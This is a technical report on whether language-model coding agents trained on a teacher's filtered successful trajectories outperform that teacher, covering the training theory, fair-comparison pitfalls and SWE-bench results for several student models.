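# Whether models trained on scaffolded agent trajectories surpass the scaffolded teacher

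## Scaffolds, teachers, students and scores

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools. Given a bug report and a codebase, it can search files, edit them and run programs, and it sees the output of each step before choosing the next. Web agents work the same way on pages, links and forms. To train such agents, developers often record one model attempting many tasks, keep the successful runs, and train a model to imitate them. The model that produced the runs is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student. The student may start as a different model or as a copy of the teacher.

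If the student outperforms its teacher when both use the same tools and prompts, its own runs should make better training data than the teacher's did, and a next round could build on them. Otherwise, the developers have a copy of the teacher. That is often worth having, since a small open model costs far less to run than a large proprietary one, but there is little reason to expect a higher score from training another student on the copy's runs.

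### One run, from issue to submission

A coding run starts with an issue, usually a bug report or feature request from GitHub, and a snapshot of the codebase from before the fix. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) described an early system for such runs that many later studies use. At each turn, the model writes a short thought and one command, and the system runs the command and returns the output.

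The agent spends its first turns finding the faulty code or reproducing the bug. A search command lists at most 50 matches, and opening a file shows a window of up to 100 lines. To reproduce a bug, the agent writes and runs a small script that triggers it. In one example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, the agent has a file of 3,093 lines open at a branch for equations of degree above three. It reasons that the code should first check that all the powers are the same, and uses a single command to replace lines 404 to 407. A syntax checker runs on every edit, and if the edit would break the file, the system discards it and prompts the model to try again. From about the fifth turn on, most runs alternate between editing and running code until the agent submits a patch, a line-by-line list of additions and deletions.

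After the agent finishes, its change is graded on two sets of tests that the agent does not see while it works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that tests that failed before the change must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass.

In this report, the scaffold (or harness) is everything except the model, including the tools, the prompts and the control loop. On 300 test issues, GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, resolved 11% through a plain Linux shell and 18% through the SWE-agent scaffold. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including every observation, thought and action and the final result.

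### From runs to a trained student

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) planted bugs in 128 working Python codebases, kept the bugs that made existing tests fail, and had a language model write an issue text for each. The teacher, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, worked in SWE-agent with a limit of 75 steps and $2 per run. It made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of these tasks, and 36% succeeded. Repeated solutions of easy tasks had made students worse, so the team kept at most three successful runs per task, which left 5,016. They trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 Coder Instruct 32B on those runs and tested it in SWE-agent under the same step limit.

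This procedure is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, also known as filtered behaviour cloning. Write a run as a sequence of observations and actions, $\tau = [o_1, a_1, \dots, o_n, a_n]$. Training adjusts the student $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

$$\sum_{\tau \in \text{kept runs}} \; \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t),$$

the log-probability of the teacher's actions, given what the teacher had seen at each point. The formula rewards agreement with the teacher, and nothing in it rewards solving a task that the teacher failed. If the student is to come out ahead, the advantage has to enter some other way, for instance through the filter, which removes the teacher's failures from what the student imitates.

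The filter needs a verifier to decide whether a run succeeded. SWE-smith used the codebase's own unit tests. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, also trained a model to read a trajectory and estimate the probability that it had solved the task. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser check that runs no tests and measures what share of a reference patch's lines reappear in the new patch. Web tasks often have no tests, so a language model may judge the run instead.

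### Scores and benchmarks

Most of the coding results come from SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real GitHub issues from 12 Python projects, and from benchmarks based on it.

- **SWE-bench Lite** has 300 of those issues, mostly self-contained bug fixes, and is cheaper to run.
- **SWE-bench Verified** has 500. OpenAI made it in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 issues, three to each issue, and dropping those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. Many of the remaining fixes are small: 161 of them change only one or two lines.
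- **SWE-bench Pro** is harder. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, 731 of them public, with reference fixes that average 107 lines across 4.1 files. To limit the chance that models had trained on the answers, they used private company code and public code under licences that discourage commercial reuse.

The resolve rate is the share of issues whose tests all pass after the agent's change. With one attempt per issue, it equals pass@1. Pass@k is the share of issues the agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If an agent has probability $p_i$ of solving issue $i$ in one attempt, pass@1 is the average of $p_i$ over the issues and pass@k is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^k$.

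A student's score on a single attempt can be far below the share of tasks it solves at least once in many attempts. The best student that Pan and colleagues trained solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 42.8% at least once in 16. If every task had the same 20.6% chance of being solved on each attempt, 16 attempts would have solved more than 97% of them. The successes must therefore be concentrated on some tasks, and the student had almost no chance of solving many of the others, even with repeated attempts.

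Verified became much less useful in 2026. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had audited the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, a sixth of the benchmark. The most common flaw was a test that accepts only one implementation. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

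The other problem was that models had been trained on some of the benchmark's tasks. SWE-bench draws on public code that model developers also use for training, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the issue text, for some tasks.

Exposure is probably a worse problem than faulty tests when comparing a student with its teacher. A test that rejects correct fixes lowers both scores, and it matters most for models near the top of the scale. But an open-weight student and a proprietary teacher have trained on different data, so part of any gap between them may come from memorization. If the student started as a copy of the teacher, both had the same exposure and the effect should largely cancel.

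OpenAI at first recommended Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. By then, frontier scores on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. A separate audit on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Absolute scores on either benchmark are no longer reliable, though the difference between two models' scores on the same tasks is still informative.

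### Three comparisons that papers mix

Papers tend to report first how much a student improves on its own starting model. Pan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. That gain measures how much the student learned, not how it compares with its teachers. The student still scored well below at least one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the SWE-smith paper lists at 53.0% in OpenHands, the scaffold that Pan's team used.

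Only a comparison of student and teacher in the same scaffold directly tests whether the student surpasses the teacher. In SWE-agent, the SWE-smith student resolved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, against 58.2% for its teacher. Yang and colleagues took the teacher's figure from the public SWE-bench leaderboard, so the two runs may differ in some settings, but the 18-point gap is probably too wide for that to change which model is ahead.

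**Student against a teacher with several attempts or extra help.** This teacher is harder to beat. Extra attempts raise a score without changing the model. When Pan's team let their trained verifier pick the best of 16 runs, the same student's score rose from 20.6% to 32.0%. Similarly, a teacher that has seen a hint or the known answer can produce successful runs on tasks it would otherwise fail. A student that loses to such a teacher may still beat the teacher's ordinary single attempt, so the loss doesn't settle whether the student has surpassed the teacher. Giving the student the extra attempts can bias the comparison in its favor. Yang and colleagues left a 51% result from another project, R2E-Gym, out of their comparison because it relied on 26 attempts per task.

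### Two kinds of teacher

The significance of a student beating its teacher depends on where the training runs came from. When the teacher is a different, stronger model, the student is usually expected to remain weaker. Shen and colleagues describe the student as "largely bounded" by its teacher's capability, though they say it can sometimes slightly surpass the teacher. They conclude that this kind of training may not be enough at the frontier, where no stronger teacher exists. To beat a stronger teacher, a student would need something the teacher lacked, perhaps from its own earlier training or from close knowledge of one codebase. If the student clearly won, it would be the better source of runs for the next round, at least on that kind of task.

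When the teacher is an earlier version of the student, it is usually also the student's starting model, so any gain over the starting model is a gain over the teacher. This makes the teacher easier to surpass. A gain is also more direct evidence that models can improve themselves through training, because no stronger model supplied the runs. However, it is unclear how much of the gain is new ability. A model that solves a task in one attempt out of five may learn to solve it every time, which raises pass@1 without adding any task the model couldn't solve before.

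Some experiments sample runs from an already trained model and then restart training from the original base model. The newly trained model surpasses its teacher only if it outscores the model that produced the runs, not just the base model.

### What a fair test holds equal

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of developers, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing only the scaffold shifts SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Differences that large could hide a student's win over its teacher or make it appear to win when it hasn't. Scores can also differ between versions of the same scaffold. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records that scores rose significantly after a February 2026 upgrade to the scaffold, environments and token limits.

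Some evaluators use one scaffold for every model, as the nonprofit Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. For a student and its teacher, the natural choice is the scaffold the teacher used to produce the training runs. That gives the student some advantage because it trained on exactly those tools, so a developer choosing between the two models would also want the teacher's score in its best scaffold.

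Shen and colleagues treat **context length**, the amount of text a model can take in at once, as the largest confounder in this field. At a limit of 32,000 tokens (word fragments), their teacher GLM-4.5-Air resolved 50.5% of Verified and a student trained on its runs resolved 46.6%. At 64,000 tokens, the scores were 57.4% and 51.7%. The student is behind at both lengths, but would appear to be ahead if its 64,000-token score were compared with the teacher's 32,000-token score. How the scaffold trims old material also matters, because some scaffolds keep only the last few tool outputs in view.

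The same step limit can hurt the student more than the teacher. In SWE-smith, 53% of the student's failures were associated with step, cost or time limits, which the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely reached. The student tended to get stuck repeating similar commands, with ten or more in a row in over a quarter of its runs, compared with under 4% of the teacher's. A higher limit might narrow the gap a little, though extra steps don't help a model that is stuck in a loop.

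The teacher and student should get the same number of attempts, and a verifier should choose among runs for both models or for neither. Scores also vary between runs, so a narrow win in a single evaluation is weak evidence that one model is better.

**Test tasks.** Evaluators often drop SWE-bench Verified tasks that fail to run on their machines. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. The effect is usually small. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out its 16 excluded tasks would move GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8% on another evaluator's leaderboard. Overlap between training and test data is a larger concern, because a student trained on the test codebases gains an advantage that may not carry over to others. SWE-Gym and SWE-smith took their training tasks from codebases outside the 12 in SWE-bench.

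## Why training on successful runs could raise or lower the score

Discarding the teacher's failed runs changes what the student imitates. A short formula gives the size of this change and the limit on what filtering alone can achieve. Apart from filtering, several things can raise the student's score relative to the teacher's, and others can lower it.

### What filtering does to the data

Let $\pi(\tau \mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher produces run $\tau$ on task $x$, and let $p(x)$ be its success rate on that task. With the failures gone, the remaining runs follow the distribution

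$$q(\tau \mid x) = \frac{\pi(\tau \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[\tau \text{ succeeds}]}{p(x)}.$$

Each successful run becomes $1/p(x)$ times as likely, and failed runs have probability zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the same construction for general rewards and shows that fine-tuning on successful runs trains the student to mimic this distribution.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, takes a simple form here. The ratio $q/\pi$ equals $1/p(x)$ for every run that $q$ can produce, so

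$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_\tau q(\tau \mid x) \log \frac{q(\tau \mid x)}{\pi(\tau \mid x)} = \log \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

Keeping only the successful runs changes the training data much more on hard tasks than on easy ones, where it has little effect. The KL divergence of the successful runs from all the teacher's runs is 0.15 bits on a task the teacher solves 90% of the time, 1 bit at 50% and 6.6 bits at 1%.

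A student that matched $q$ exactly would solve every training task on every attempt. It wouldn't do that on new tasks, because some of what made a run succeed was specific to its task, such as a lucky guess about which file to open. General habits, such as reproducing a bug before editing the code, are more likely to carry over.

Suppose a teacher uses two strategies equally often. Strategy A succeeds 80% of the time and strategy B 20%, so the teacher scores 50%. Out of 100 runs, 40 successes come from A and 10 from B. A student that copies the mix of strategies in the successful runs uses A 80% of the time and scores $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$. If the student then becomes the teacher for another round, the odds of using A rather than B quadruple again, to 16 to 1.

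| Model | Share of runs using A | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 50% |
| After round 1 | 80% | 68% |
| After round 2 | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| After round 3 | 98.5% | 79.1% |
| Limit | 100% | 80% |

In general, the gain from one round equals the variance of the success rates across strategies divided by their mean, which here is $0.09/0.5 = 0.18$, or 18 percentage points. If the teacher always uses the same strategy, the variance is zero and filtering produces no gain.

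*Beyond Human Data* (2023) treats such rounds as expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between generating data with a fixed model and fitting a new model to that data. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that repeated imitation weighted by reward converges to the best possible policy. The proof assumes that there is no function approximation, meaning that the model can set its behaviour in each situation independently. A neural network can't do this because it uses the same weights in every situation.

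The example stops at 80% because filtering can't do better than the best strategy in the sampled runs, which is A. A third strategy with a 95% success rate wouldn't help if the teacher never used it, because filtering only rescales probabilities and would leave this one at zero. Rare strategies can also be missed by chance. If the teacher uses a strategy in one of every 1,000 runs on average, a set of 100 runs will miss it about 90% of the time.

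*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) connects imitation of successes to the success rate itself. The proof writes the student's success rate $J(\theta)$ as an average over the teacher's runs, each weighted by the ratio $u = \pi_\theta(\tau)/\pi(\tau)$, and applies the inequality $u \geq 1 + \log u$. Rearranged, the result is

$$J(\theta) \;\geq\; J(\text{teacher}) + \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\mathbf{1}[\tau \text{ succeeds}]\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(\tau) - \log \pi(\tau)\big)\Big].$$

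The derivation assumes that the student only produces runs the teacher could also have produced. If the student starts as a copy of the teacher, the last term starts at zero, and training that makes the successful runs more likely on average raises the guaranteed score. For a smaller student from another model family, the term usually starts far below zero because the student assigns much lower probability to the teacher's long runs than the teacher does, so the inequality guarantees nothing useful. Even for a copy, the inequality only covers the kinds of task in the training set, and it needs enough runs to estimate the average well.

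### Other ways to come out ahead

A student can outperform a teacher whose errors are random. Suppose a step has ten possible actions, and a noisy teacher picks the right one 70% of the time and otherwise chooses at random among all ten. The right action then has a probability of 73% and each wrong one 3%. A perfect imitator learns the same probabilities, but if it always takes its most probable action, it is right every time. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a single expert whose errors are uniformly random. The student needs a low sampling temperature, which makes it strongly favour its most probable outputs. The paper also proves that without a low temperature, a student can never beat the best of its experts, because plain imitation averages the experts and an average can't exceed the maximum.

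Averaging several teachers can cancel their errors in the same way. Suppose five experts are each perfect on a different fifth of the problems and guess at random among ten answers on the rest. Each expert scores 28%. In the averaged distribution, the right answer to any problem has a probability of 28% and each wrong answer 8%, so a student that takes the most probable answer scores 100%. Real teachers' strengths rarely complement each other this well. The proofs also assume unlimited data, a student that can fit any function, and experts who all face the same inputs. If the teachers share a mistake and make it more often than they make the right choice, a low temperature makes the student favor the mistake even more.

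Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess by training 50-million-parameter models on human games from Lichess, with players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players below 1000 and 1300 reached roughly 1500. The model trained on players below 1500 didn't surpass them, and its training games were the least varied in the common positions where the team could measure variety. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions, probably ones where a weak player would blunder. Zhang and colleagues describe this as removing errors, with no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't have found.

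Unlike a human chess player, a language-model teacher has a temperature setting, and lowering it may capture much of the same benefit without any training. A student that scores higher only because it ran at a better temperature hasn't really surpassed its teacher. The benefit of combining several teachers is harder to reproduce by changing the temperature. A verifier makes combining them easier because it can identify which teacher solved each task.

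**Search stored in the weights.** Training a model on its own output can't give it new information unless something outside the model supplies it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept this and argue that the gain is computational. Models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. A developer can sample $N$ answers, keep the one the model scores highest, and train on it, so that the model then produces in one attempt an answer that previously took $N$. The paper calls this sharpening.

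Their analysis uses the model's own probability for a whole answer as the score. How much sampling it takes depends on the coverage coefficient

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^\star(x)$ is the highest-scoring answer to prompt $x$. If that answer has a probability of 1 in 100 on every prompt, the coefficient is 100. If it has a probability of one in a million on only 1% of prompts, those prompts alone add 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow in proportion to the coefficient for any method that only samples from the model and reads off probabilities. Fine-tuning on the best of $N$ comes close to this limit, provided that the student can represent the best-of-$N$ distribution. They also show that reinforcement learning with active exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage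 under further assumptions. Imitating a fixed set of runs has no such way out.

Sharpening a model improves it only if its high-probability answers are better answers. In tests of seven models on six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Coding agents don't have to rely on probability as a sign of quality, because unit tests provide outside information about which runs worked. But the teacher still has to produce a working run.

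A student can also beat a teacher of the same design when the teacher's outputs aren't filtered. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello et al., 2018) trained image classifiers, then trained new networks of the same design from a fresh random start to match the first networks' output probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 image classes, all four students that used the DenseNet design beat their teachers, with error rates falling by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points (from 18.25% to 16.95% in the largest case). On the easier CIFAR-10, five of eight students did better than their teachers and three did worse. Two language models also improved on Penn Treebank, a text-prediction benchmark, though those students trained on the true next words as well as the teacher's outputs.

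Students may beat their teachers partly because a teacher's probabilities contain more information than a label alone. But when Furlanello and colleagues shuffled the probabilities of all but the top class, the students still beat their teachers, so information about similarities between particular classes can't fully explain the gains. The gains levelled off after a few generations. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that an ensemble of successive generations did worse than an ensemble of independently trained networks.

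It is unclear how much of this applies to agents. A born-again student is trained on the teacher's full distribution over classes for every example, while an agent student is usually trained only on the action the teacher sampled. The agent student also starts from pretrained weights, so it gets less of any benefit that comes from training from scratch.

**A stronger starting model.** If the student already has the needed ability, a weaker teacher may only have to show it what the task is. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned strong models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much weaker ones. They took the gap between the weak teacher's score and the score of the same strong model trained on correct labels, and measured how much of it the student closed. With GPT-4 as the student and a GPT-2-level teacher, plain fine-tuning typically closed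 about half the gap on language tasks. On chess puzzles, the share was near zero for the weakest teachers and above 40% for some teachers closer to the student's level. On predicting human preferences between chatbot answers, it was usually about 10%.

The effect depends on the student failing to learn the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should reproduce the teacher perfectly, including its errors. In their experiments, larger students copied fewer of the errors, but many students got worse later in training, as they began to fit the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves, for regression and under certain assumptions, that the student's advantage is at least as large as its disagreement with the teacher. All these results concern single predictions, whereas an agent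 has to get a whole sequence of actions right.

### Errors that compound over a long run

An imitation student learns what the teacher did in situations that the teacher reached. Once the student makes a mistake, it may face a situation unlike any in its training data, where further mistakes are more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the run's length. If the student departs from the teacher's action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the teacher reaches, and each of $T$ steps costs between 0 and 1, then

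$$J_{\text{cost}}(\text{student}) \leq J_{\text{cost}}(\text{teacher}) + T^2 \epsilon.$$

With 30 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound allows up to 9 extra costly steps, compared with an expected 0.3 if errors stayed isolated. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the bound is tight, meaning that the number of costly steps does grow this fast on some problems.

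A coding run either passes or fails, so it can lose at most one success, and the bound shrinks to $T\epsilon$, or 30 percentage points in the same example. The chance of completing 30 steps without departing from the teacher is $0.99^{30} = 74\%$, which leaves a 26% chance of departing at least once, close to the bound. If every departure ruined the run, a student of a teacher that scores 60% would score about 44%, or about 33% at a 2% error rate. Real agents should do better, since many departures are harmless (a different search command can find the same file).

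Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$ if the teacher could recover from any mistake within a few steps and the student imitates the teacher well in the situations the student itself reaches. Successful runs may be poor training for recovery, because the filter probably removes many of the runs in which something went badly wrong. The repeated commands in the SWE-smith student's runs look like a failure to recover. The next section covers one remedy, which is to have the teacher correct the student's own runs.

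*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions, even when the learner can query the teacher during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed which assumptions are enough. With the log-probability objective that language models use, the loss need not grow with run length if the total reward is bounded, the student can represent the teacher, and one set of parameters handles every step. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert didn't widen as runs got longer.

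The assumption that a small student can represent a large teacher is doubtful. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when this assumption fails, the student's error can grow with sequence length even if a good student exists within the same model class, and that no objective that adds up losses token by token can fully prevent this. The paper gives distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example. A student that starts as a copy of its teacher is much less exposed to this problem because it can represent the teacher's behaviour, though representing the filtered version of that behaviour may still be difficult.

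### Missing tasks and too many easy ones

A task that the teacher never solves adds nothing to the training set. *Marathoner* (2026) ran the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 53,000 tasks in each of three scaffolds. Filtering left 14,159 successful runs from Claude Code, 13,583 from Codex and 13,078 from OpenClaw, so at least 73% of the tasks in each scaffold supplied no training run. More attempts can add a task only if the teacher sometimes solves it, and they add rarely solved tasks slowly. A task with a 1% success rate has about a 4% chance of appearing in the data after four attempts.

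Dropping whole failed runs also discards correct steps. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a manual review of 20 coding runs found that at most 24% of the steps in unresolved runs were mistakes. The method uses a language model to mark the bad steps and trains the student on the rest, so the student can learn something from tasks the teacher failed. However, these runs don't show how to finish the task.

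Among the tasks that remain, the easy ones supply most of the successful runs. With the same number of attempts per task, each task's share of these runs is proportional to $p(x)$. Ten attempts each at a task with a 90% success rate and one with a 10% success rate give, on average, nine successful runs of the easy task and one of the hard task. By the divergence formula, the easy task's data differs from the teacher's usual behaviour by 0.15 bits and the hard task's by 3.3 bits. Most of the training set therefore trains the student to do what the teacher would nearly always have done.

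*TailSFT* (2026) makes a similar point about coverage, the chance of finding a useful response through repeated sampling. Raising the probability of responses that are already easy to find doesn't widen coverage, so the method stops training on the examples whose loss has fallen most. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes models that learn from their own verified attempts. The work this takes normally grows as $C/\epsilon$, where $C$ measures how poorly the starting model covers correct reasoning and $\epsilon$ is the target error rate. Concentrating on problems the current model still gets wrong reduces this to roughly $C + 1/\epsilon$. With $C = 100$ and a 1% error target, that is 200 units instead of 10,000. The theorem assumes that the model class contains a perfect model, and poor coverage still adds work at the start.

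Developers can also rebalance the data by capping runs per task, which a later section covers, or by repeating the rare successes. The training set in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) may contain several copies of one run, and each copy counts again in the loss without adding an independent solution. If a hard task has only one success, the student may memorise incidental details of that run.

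### Runs that pass but shouldn't

Suppose a verifier accepts a share $a$ of the correct runs and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. Its precision, the proportion of accepted runs that are really correct, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}.$$

A fairly good verifier might accept 90% of correct runs ($a = 90\%$) and 10% of incorrect ones ($b = 10\%$). On tasks that the teacher solves half the time, 90% of the accepted runs are then correct. That share falls to 50% on tasks the teacher solves 10% of the time, and to about 16% on tasks it solves 2% of the time. A verifier that works well on ordinary tasks can therefore accept mostly failed runs on the hardest ones, and sampling more runs doesn't change the proportion.

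The harm from accepting wrong runs depends on which strategy they come from. In the two-strategy example, if the verifier accepts every correct run plus 10% of the wrong runs from each strategy, the first-round student scores 64.7% instead of 68%, so random verifier errors remove only a small part of the gain. The verifier might instead accept wrong runs only from B, perhaps because B tends to produce patches that satisfy weak tests. If it accepts 75% of them, both strategies pass equally often and the student stays at 50%. If it accepts all of them, the student falls to 46.7%, and further rounds drive the score towards B's success rate of 20% because each round increases B's share of the training data.

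Lucky runs cause a related problem even when the tests are perfect. An agent may misdiagnose a bug and still make a change that fixes it, and the student then learns the wrong diagnosis along with the patch. This wouldn't show up in the precision figure, because the final result is correct.

### Predictions to test

The theory gives fairly different expectations for different kinds of student.

- A student that starts as a copy of its teacher should improve on pass@1 after one round, with smaller gains in later rounds. The gains should be largest on tasks like those the teacher solved only some of the time.
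- Its pass@k for large $k$ should rise much less, and it may fall. If strategy B is the only one that works on a few tasks, a student that has given B up will lose them.
- A smaller student of a stronger teacher should usually stay behind, and the gap should widen on longer runs. Training on corrections of its own mistakes should narrow the gap.
- A student of several teachers has a better chance of beating each of them if they succeed on different tasks. If they all solve the same tasks, adding teachers should help little.
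- Removing the filter should remove most of the gain for a model trained on its own runs. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.405 over five benchmarks before such training, 0.421 after training on filtered runs and 0.205 after training on unfiltered ones. The direction fits, but the formula predicts roughly no change for unfiltered runs, so the collapse must have some other cause. In another project, which a later section covers, filtering made no difference.

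## Students trained on a stronger model's coding runs

In theory, a small student that imitates a stronger teacher should usually remain weaker than the teacher, and SWE-bench results so far are consistent with this. An early student resolved about two-fifths as many issues as its better teacher, while the best students of 2026 resolve nearly nine-tenths as many as their teachers. In one small experiment, a student beat the weaker of its two teachers. None of the comparisons below shows a student outperforming the teacher that supplied most of its training runs, though some teachers have no score in the student's scaffold.

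### Proprietary teachers

To train a student, Pan and colleagues first needed tasks on which they could check its teachers' runs. SWE-bench's training set has about 19,000 issues but no environments for running the code. The team collected 2,438 issues from 11 other Python projects, set up the software for each one partly by hand, and kept an issue only if the human developers' fix made more tests pass. This took about 200 hours of human labour. Fixes in the resulting environment, SWE-Gym, change 70 lines on average, compared with 33 in SWE-bench.

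On an easier subset of 230 of these tasks, with one attempt per task and a limit of 50 turns, the stronger teacher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 29% and the weaker, GPT-4o, solved 8%. Pan's team still did most of their sampling with GPT-4o, which produced 424 of the 491 successful runs, so the student learned mostly from the weaker teacher. Nearly a third of its training runs came from a single codebase.

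On SWE-bench Lite, training raised the student from 3.0% to 15.3%, nearly as large a gain as on Verified. Pan and colleagues didn't compare it with its teachers, but Yang and colleagues list public leaderboard scores for both in the same scaffold, OpenHands. On Lite, GPT-4o resolved 22.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41.7%, so the student trailed both. The comparison is rough, because the leaderboard runs may have used other versions of the models, and the student could take in only 32,000 tokens. Training on more runs would probably have helped, since the student's score was still rising when the team's computing budget ran out.

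SWE-smith used ten times as many runs and a stronger teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its student still scored 18 points lower than the teacher on Verified. The two models ran in SWE-agent with slightly different settings. The teacher called its tools through a structured interface, while the student wrote its commands between XML tags and was given only its five most recent tool outputs. These differences may have lowered the student's score, but they probably don't explain the full 18-point gap.

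Training on the teacher's runs barely improved the student outside Python. Yang and colleagues built SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 issues in nine other programming languages, and ran the models on it in SWE-agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43%, the student 8.4% and the student's starting model 6.5%. In some of the runs the team reviewed, the student wrote Python-like code into files in other languages.

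In a smaller SWE-smith experiment, the student outscored one of its two teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 535 of 800 tasks, and GPT-4o solved 89 of 200. The team trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on 500 of these successful runs, and it resolved 28.2% of SWE-bench Verified. On the leaderboard, GPT-4o scores 23.0% with SWE-agent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 33.6% with it.

GPT-4o supplied only about one in seven of the successful runs, so beating it is a low bar for a student that mostly imitated Claude. A model that acted like Claude six times out of seven and like GPT-4o the rest of the time would have scored about 32%. The student scored lower, so there is no sign that it combined its teachers' strengths. SWE-agent also seems to have suited Claude 3.5 Sonnet badly, since the same model has a leaderboard score of 53.0% in OpenHands. Even if the student had passed Claude's 33.6%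 in SWE-agent, it would still have been far behind Claude in OpenHands.

### Open-weight teachers

By 2026, several teams were using open-weight teachers and far more runs. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took tasks from SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and two similar collections. Its teachers, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempted each task 3 to 12 times in R2E-Gym, a lightweight scaffold adapted from OpenHands. The team dropped tasks that the teachers always or never solved. Training on about 60,000 samples raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the same starting model as in SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, from 6.2% to 57.8% on Verified. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.4%.

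The closest figures for the teachers come from their successors, which Song and colleagues ran in the same scaffold. MiniMax-M2.1 resolved 68.4% and GLM-4.7 resolved 66.2%. The teachers are older and probably somewhat weaker, so the student likely trails them by less than it trails the successors. After reinforcement learning, the student could even match one of its teachers.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, built the tasks automatically. In their system, Scale-SWE, one agent sets up the environment for a past code change, a second writes tests for it and a third writes the issue text. This produced 100,000 tasks from 5,200 codebases, and a manual audit of 100 tasks found 94 valid. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, attempted each of 25,000 tasks five times, and 71,498 of these runs passed all the tests. The student, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, has 30 billion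 parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. After training, its score on Verified in OpenHands rose from 22.0% to 64.0%.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the same teacher, student and training procedure to older sets of tasks. The student reached 54.8% with SWE-Gym's tasks and 54.6% with SWE-smith's. The original SWE-Gym student had scored 20.6%, so most of the progress since then must have come from something other than better tasks. The later student started from a stronger model, had a stronger teacher and could train on much longer runs.

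In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B as the only teacher and trained the student in two stages. In the first stage, the teacher could read and edit files but not run the project's code, so the team didn't need a working environment for each task. The team kept 300,000 of these runs on 150,000 tasks. The second stage added about 13,000 runs in which the teacher could execute code and tests. The largest student, SWE-Hero-32B, resolved 62.2% of Verified in OpenHands, compared with 69.6% for the teacher.

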